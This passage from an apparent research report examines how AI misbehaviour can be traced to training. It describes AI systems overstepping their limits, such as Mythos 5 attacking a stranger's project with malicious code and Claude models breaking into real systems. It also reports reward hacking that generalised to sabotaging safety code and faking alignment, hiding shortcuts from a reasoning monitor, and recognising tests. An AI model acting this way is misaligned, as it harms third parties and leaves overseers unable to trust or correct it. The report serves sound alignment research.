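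A researcher who had worked on password-locked networks replied to Cloud and Slocum with an estimate of the likely error. In a small comparison, locks added by finetuning were more fragile than locks that networks had learned from the start. The researcher therefore guessed that unlocking a network takes two to ten times as many examples as the study had found. An estimate like this is more useful than ignoring the problem or discarding the result, though the researcher admitted that the comparison was too simple to give much confidence in the range.

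Researchers agree less about how to make organisms more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible. Adding one unrelated text for every ten about the false facts greatly weakened the trace in their experiments. With equal amounts, the agents mostly failed, although one network also learned the facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts and matched how often the quirk appeared. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and clearly easier in two, and it made little difference in four.

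Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. Their medical organisms had almost no readable trace before mixing, and mixing made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one set of chats mixed in, 11.1% of the organisms' answers used bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the original network's. The three studies used different networks, behaviours and added text, so each recommendation may be right for the organisms tested in that study but is less useful to someone building a new kind.

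Integrating the behaviour into ordinary post-training is arguably more realistic, because it imitates a way natural quirks could arise. It is also expensive and requires data that most developers keep private. Students of teachers trained on preferences are much cheaper to make and at least as hard to read, but that doesn't necessarily make them like natural networks. Unless natural quirks turn out to be equally hard to find, these students work better as a worst case than as a realistic one.

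OpenAI's goblins would make a good test of which organisms are realistic, because nobody set out to create the quirk and OpenAI knows which reward caused it. Researchers could use each of the seven recipes to make an earlier version of the same language model mention goblins, matching how often they appear. They could then use the same tools on these organisms and on the model that developed the habit naturally. If one recipe consistently gave results similar to the natural case, that would be some evidence for using it to study other quirks. Researchers would still need a separate reason to trust it for deception, which a network might have learned to hide.

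## Tracing a system's misbehaviour to its training

Even a model organism that matched a natural case in every way would show only that a certain kind of training can produce the behaviour. To show that such training did produce it in a particular system, researchers have to establish that the suspected cause was part of that system's training, and that the same training without it would not have produced the behaviour. Outsiders seldom know what the training included and can hardly ever test what would have happened without the suspected cause, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other networks.

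### Insecure code and bad taste in music

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the finetuned model unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

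The control datasets are more informative about the cause than the 20% figure. Training on secure code did not make the network misaligned, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a good reason, such as a computer security class. Flawed code was therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the examples apparently also had to show an assistant harming someone who had asked for help. Training on examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests made the network much more willing to help with such requests but produced far less general misalignment, so the original effect was not simply a loss of safety training.

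The form of the examples matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote several datasets as short computer functions that returned the same content. One dataset contained bad medical advice, and another contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos", which can also cause emergent misalignment. On average, misalignment was 52.5% lower when the content came as code. Both the assistant's apparent intent and the format make a difference here, and a theory that mentions only "bad data" leaves them out.

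These experiments show what to look for in a deployed system's training records. Someone searching only for harmful material might overlook harmless-looking examples that cause misbehaviour, or wrongly blame flawed code that users had asked for. The experiments don't show what caused any deployed system's misbehaviour, because nobody would train a product on insecure code alone.

### One direction or several

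Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks. They compared a finetuned network's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and took the difference between the averages:

r = average(h on misaligned answers) − average(h on aligned answers).

This gives a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align: 1 means they are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The directions from networks that had become misaligned on different datasets mostly had similarities above 0.8, and removing the direction from the activations reduced the misalignment. Soligo's team concluded that the networks had converged on a shared representation of misalignment.

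Li and colleagues suspected that the directions agreed because the datasets had a similar format, with users asking for advice. They tested this in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open language model. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, at −0.04. The team then removed each direction from the network trained on bad medical advice. Before this, 4.48% of the network's answers were both misaligned and coherent. Removing the medical-advice direction cut this share to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

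So developers cannot make every network safe by removing the same direction. It is less clear why the rate more than tripled. If two directions are at right angles, removing one should leave the other unchanged, which would explain the lack of improvement but not the increase. The insecure-code direction may have carried something that had been restraining the medical network, or any sizeable disturbance at that layer might have had the same effect. Removing random directions of similar strength would help distinguish these possibilities.

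A universal direction would have been of limited use for tracing causes. If medical advice, insecure code and cheating in training all led to the same direction, finding it in a deployed system would reveal something about the mechanism but not which of the three had produced it, just as the stripes in Niger don't show whether roots or running water made them. A direction that depends on the data might help identify its source, but researchers would first have to show that such directions differ reliably between candidate datasets. This comparison covers only a few datasets in two networks.

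Another of the team's results could help trace misbehaviour to training. The team recorded each network's activations on 822 questions that ordinary users had asked chatbots, before finetuning the network. They measured how far each question's activations were from the average for the finetuning prompts, then compared this distance with how harmful the finetuned network's answer was. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, so the networks tended to behave worst on questions that resembled their finetuning data. Before finetuning, the correlation was −0.07.

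Someone with a list of suspect datasets could therefore check which of them best predicts where a system misbehaves. They would need the datasets and an earlier copy of the network, which outsiders rarely have. The advice datasets also tended to lie close to open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, so for these datasets, though not for insecure code, closeness itself may not have mattered. Just adding random tokens to the end of a question also often changed the answers considerably, in ways distance did not predict.

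Li's team also uses the pattern to argue against the popular explanation that the finetuned network has taken on an evil persona. Networks that were only told to be evil showed almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). But the correlation varied widely between networks. With the evil instruction, it was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, nearly the same as Olmo's −0.65 after finetuning. So in Olmo, at least, we can't tell from the pattern whether a network has learned from insecure code or is playing a villain.

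### Cheating on real training tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment much closer to ordinary training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a program can exit early with a code that signals success, so its tests appear to have passed. The team gave a pretrained language model information about such tricks, using either invented documents or a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable.

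The language model learned to cheat, as the team had expected. It also began to do things that nobody had trained it to do. It reasoned about malicious goals, pretended to be better aligned than it was, and cooperated with malicious users. When the team asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The team then looked for ways to prevent the wider misbehaviour. Preventing the cheating worked. Safety training on ordinary chats worked only in chats. The language model still misbehaved when carrying out tasks, though more varied safety training helped there too. The most informative change was a single line in the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75–90%.

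This resembles Betley's result with the computer security class. In both experiments, the behaviour that training rewarded or demonstrated stayed much the same, but its effects depended on whether the context made it legitimate. Cheating alone therefore can't explain the wider misalignment. A developer who found a lot of cheating in its training records would also need to know how the prompts had described the tasks.

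The tasks and much of the training method were real, but MacDiarmid's team had chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on and had supplied information about the tricks. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces this kind of misalignment. It does give some support to Järviniemi and colleagues' conjecture that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, because MacDiarmid's team produced the same split by giving safety training only on chats. Whether Mythos 5 developed this split the same way depends on what was in its training.

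### Stories about AI in the training text

Before a language model is trained to be an assistant, it is trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deception. Some researchers worry that it learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch, which few researchers can afford. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

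The team trained four versions with 6.9 billion weights each, on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary text from the web. For the second, the team removed most of the text about AI, which made up about 9% of the documents. The other two used the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In the third version, these documents described AI systems that did something harmful, such as preserving their own goals against their developers' wishes. In the fourth, they described systems that made the right choice in similar situations.

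The test consisted of 4,174 imaginary situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For 2,671 of these, the team had written invented documents about AI systems in similar situations. They wrote none for the rest, to see whether the effects would spread. Before any post-training, the language models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
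| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to new situations. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Adding millions of documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the situations they covered and none on the others. Removing text about AI reduced misalignment in both kinds of situation, but the filter also targeted general discussion of AI, so the reduction may have come from losing something other than frightening stories.

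Even a clear difference between two networks doesn't show which individual choices the training text caused. Suppose the ordinary network chooses wrongly in 45 of 100 situations, and the one trained without text about AI chooses wrongly in 31. The second network must have got at least 14 of those 45 right, but it could have got all 45 right and gone wrong in 31 others. Comparing the networks situation by situation would narrow this range, though some of the differences might come from chance in training. The margins of error that Tice's team gives reflect eight ways of presenting the questions rather than repeated training runs.

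All four versions then went through the same post-training, which reversed the result for bad examples. The network trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was now less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Other ways of adding the documents did produce a lasting increase in misalignment. Good examples still helped after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose wrongly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

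Tice and colleagues have therefore shown that training on text about AI can change how language models answer questions about AI. Their models are much smaller than the leading systems, and choosing between two written options is very different from operating a computer for hours. Their result does not show that Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project because its training text described AI systems doing such things. To test this, Anthropic would have to filter that text and repeat the training, including every stage after pretraining, because the later stages can reverse the effect.

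### A penalty in the wrong place

A developer could also run an experiment on its own training by mistake. It might mean to penalise a network for taking shortcuts, but apply the penalty to the network's written reasoning. The network might then take more shortcuts without mentioning them. It would appear to have improved because it would write about shortcuts much less often.

A small calculation shows why a penalty of this kind could have that effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns one point, an honest attempt earns one point 30% of the time, and the penalty takes off half a point whenever the network mentions a shortcut. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.5 and an unmentioned one earns 1. Training will then favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it, whether or not the network intends to hide anything.

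The developer in this example would have unusually good evidence about a cause, because it would know that training included the penalty. The rise in unmentioned shortcuts would also count against the most comforting explanation, that the network had stopped mentioning shortcuts only because it had stopped taking them. But the developer still wouldn't know what the penalty had changed inside the network. The penalty might have taught the network to stop mentioning a step that it still went through, or it might have favoured shortcuts that the network took without much reasoning in the first place. Both could produce the same counts of shortcuts, but a monitor that examined activations would be more likely to detect the first.

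To check whether the penalty caused the whole rise, someone would have to retrain the model without it, starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) made before the penalty took effect. Without this test, they could not rule out a contribution from something else that changed during the run. Outsiders would not have the developer's checkpoints or its records of which answers the penalty affected.

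### What the Mythos 5 replays tested

UK AISI could not retrain Mythos 5, but it could replay the incident and change what the system read. An explicit instruction nearly always stopped the attack, but sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real did not. This counted against the explanation that the system had simply made a mistake, and the investigators also tested several other explanations.

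One possible cause was the summaries that Mythos 5 wrote for itself, which used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services and might have misled it when it reread them. The investigators replaced these words with neutral ones in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the wording was not necessary for the attack to continue. It might still have helped the attack begin, since the replays started when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the malicious code.

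Lack of ability is another possible explanation, because a system that reasons badly might misread the evidence. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments about the maintainer than less capable Anthropic language models did. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 25 replays with all sixteen pieces of evidence in place and asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found nothing to support this. An ordinary misreading should not become more common in this way. The increase fits the idea that the attack was shaping the conclusion, though Mythos 5 might also have been picking up signs of the simulation.

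Similar behaviour also occurred in other tasks. The investigators wrote 100 other scenarios in which a language model had a cybersecurity exercise to complete and could attack an unrelated third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four systems. In a separate comparison, UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable language models to cheat more in cyber tests, and concluded that the details of their training had a large influence. That conclusion is reasonable, but training involves thousands of choices, and comparing finished systems can't show which of them mattered.

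The replays and the scenarios did not test one obvious explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because nothing else had worked. Every replay began after permitted methods had failed, and every new scenario began with a summary of failed attempts. According to Cyber Daily, UK AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and it believes this pushed the systems towards more transgressive solutions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. Being stuck can't be the whole explanation, since other systems faced the same failed attempts in the 100 scenarios and mostly did not attack. But it may have made a difference for Mythos 5, and researchers could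 find out by rerunning the scenarios with a permitted method that works.

The point at which a replay starts also affects what it tests. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks hardly ever stopped once they had begun. If so, a replay that starts just before the malicious submission tests what can stop an attack in progress. Evidence about the maintainer might have had more effect if Mythos 5 had seen it several hours earlier.

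Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs in the 100 scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's October assessment suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason. UK AISI can't rule out that newer systems behave better because they recognise the test. In 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and its successors did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right. Outsiders might separate them by comparing only the runs in which the older and newer systems didn't mention a test, although a system can suspect one without writing it down.

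### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic could examine evidence that outsiders can't. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which its Claude language models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In July, it had said that the models seemed to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In the assessment, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. In this report's terms, Anthropic had presented a how-possibly explanation as a how-actually one before testing it.

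One test used the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The evidence was therefore clear enough to interpret correctly, and something about the preceding work had changed how Mythos 5 interpreted it. Making the evidence somewhat clearer during the task had little effect on the attack, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

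Other language models responded to different changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research system had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so its apparent caution in the original transcript was misleading. Similar incidents can have different causes, so finding the cause in one system doesn't establish the cause in another.

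Anthropic searched its training data and its earlier language models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. It did find examples in reinforcement learning records, but they did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the training tasks did not directly encourage such reasoning.

The flat rate is evidence against the simplest explanation, that training reinforced biased reasoning because it earned reward. The training tasks could still have caused the behaviour in another way. MacDiarmid's language model was never rewarded for sabotaging code, but it learned to do so because its cheating generalised to sabotage. Searching the records for biased reasoning could miss a cause that looked different, such as rewards for persisting with tasks that should have been abandoned.

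Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Because Anthropic changed the training itself, this is good evidence that the added tasks can reduce the behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, since a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as when aspirin relieves a headache.

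Later training makes misbehaviour harder to trace because it can weaken or strengthen habits it wasn't aimed at. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) further trained 108 model organisms to give consistent answers, a common kind of training that needs no examples of correct behaviour. This generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Much of the reduction came from training the models on their own answers, whether or not those answers had been selected for consistency.

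When stages interact in this way, there may be no correct way to divide responsibility between them. Suppose that one stage of training gives a network a harmful habit that shows in 10% of runs, and a later stage raises this to 60%. Without the first stage, the second would have no habit to strengthen, so the rate would fall by 60 percentage points, to zero. Without the second, it would fall by 50 points, to 10%. These effects add up to 110 points, so they can't be treated as shares of the 60%. Both stages are causes, and developers could remove most of the behaviour by changing either.

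If Anthropic has kept enough checkpoints of Mythos 5, it could narrow the search to a few stages of training by replaying the incident on each checkpoint to see when the attacks first appear and when they become common. It could then repeat those stages from the preceding checkpoint, leaving out one suspected cause at a time, such as tasks that rewarded forbidden methods. A sharp fall in attacks would show that the omitted cause made a difference in Mythos 5's own training, which no experiment on another network can show. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is reviewing the incidents, and its agreement with Anthropic on the earlier ones lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. Everyone else has to rely on what the two organisations publish.
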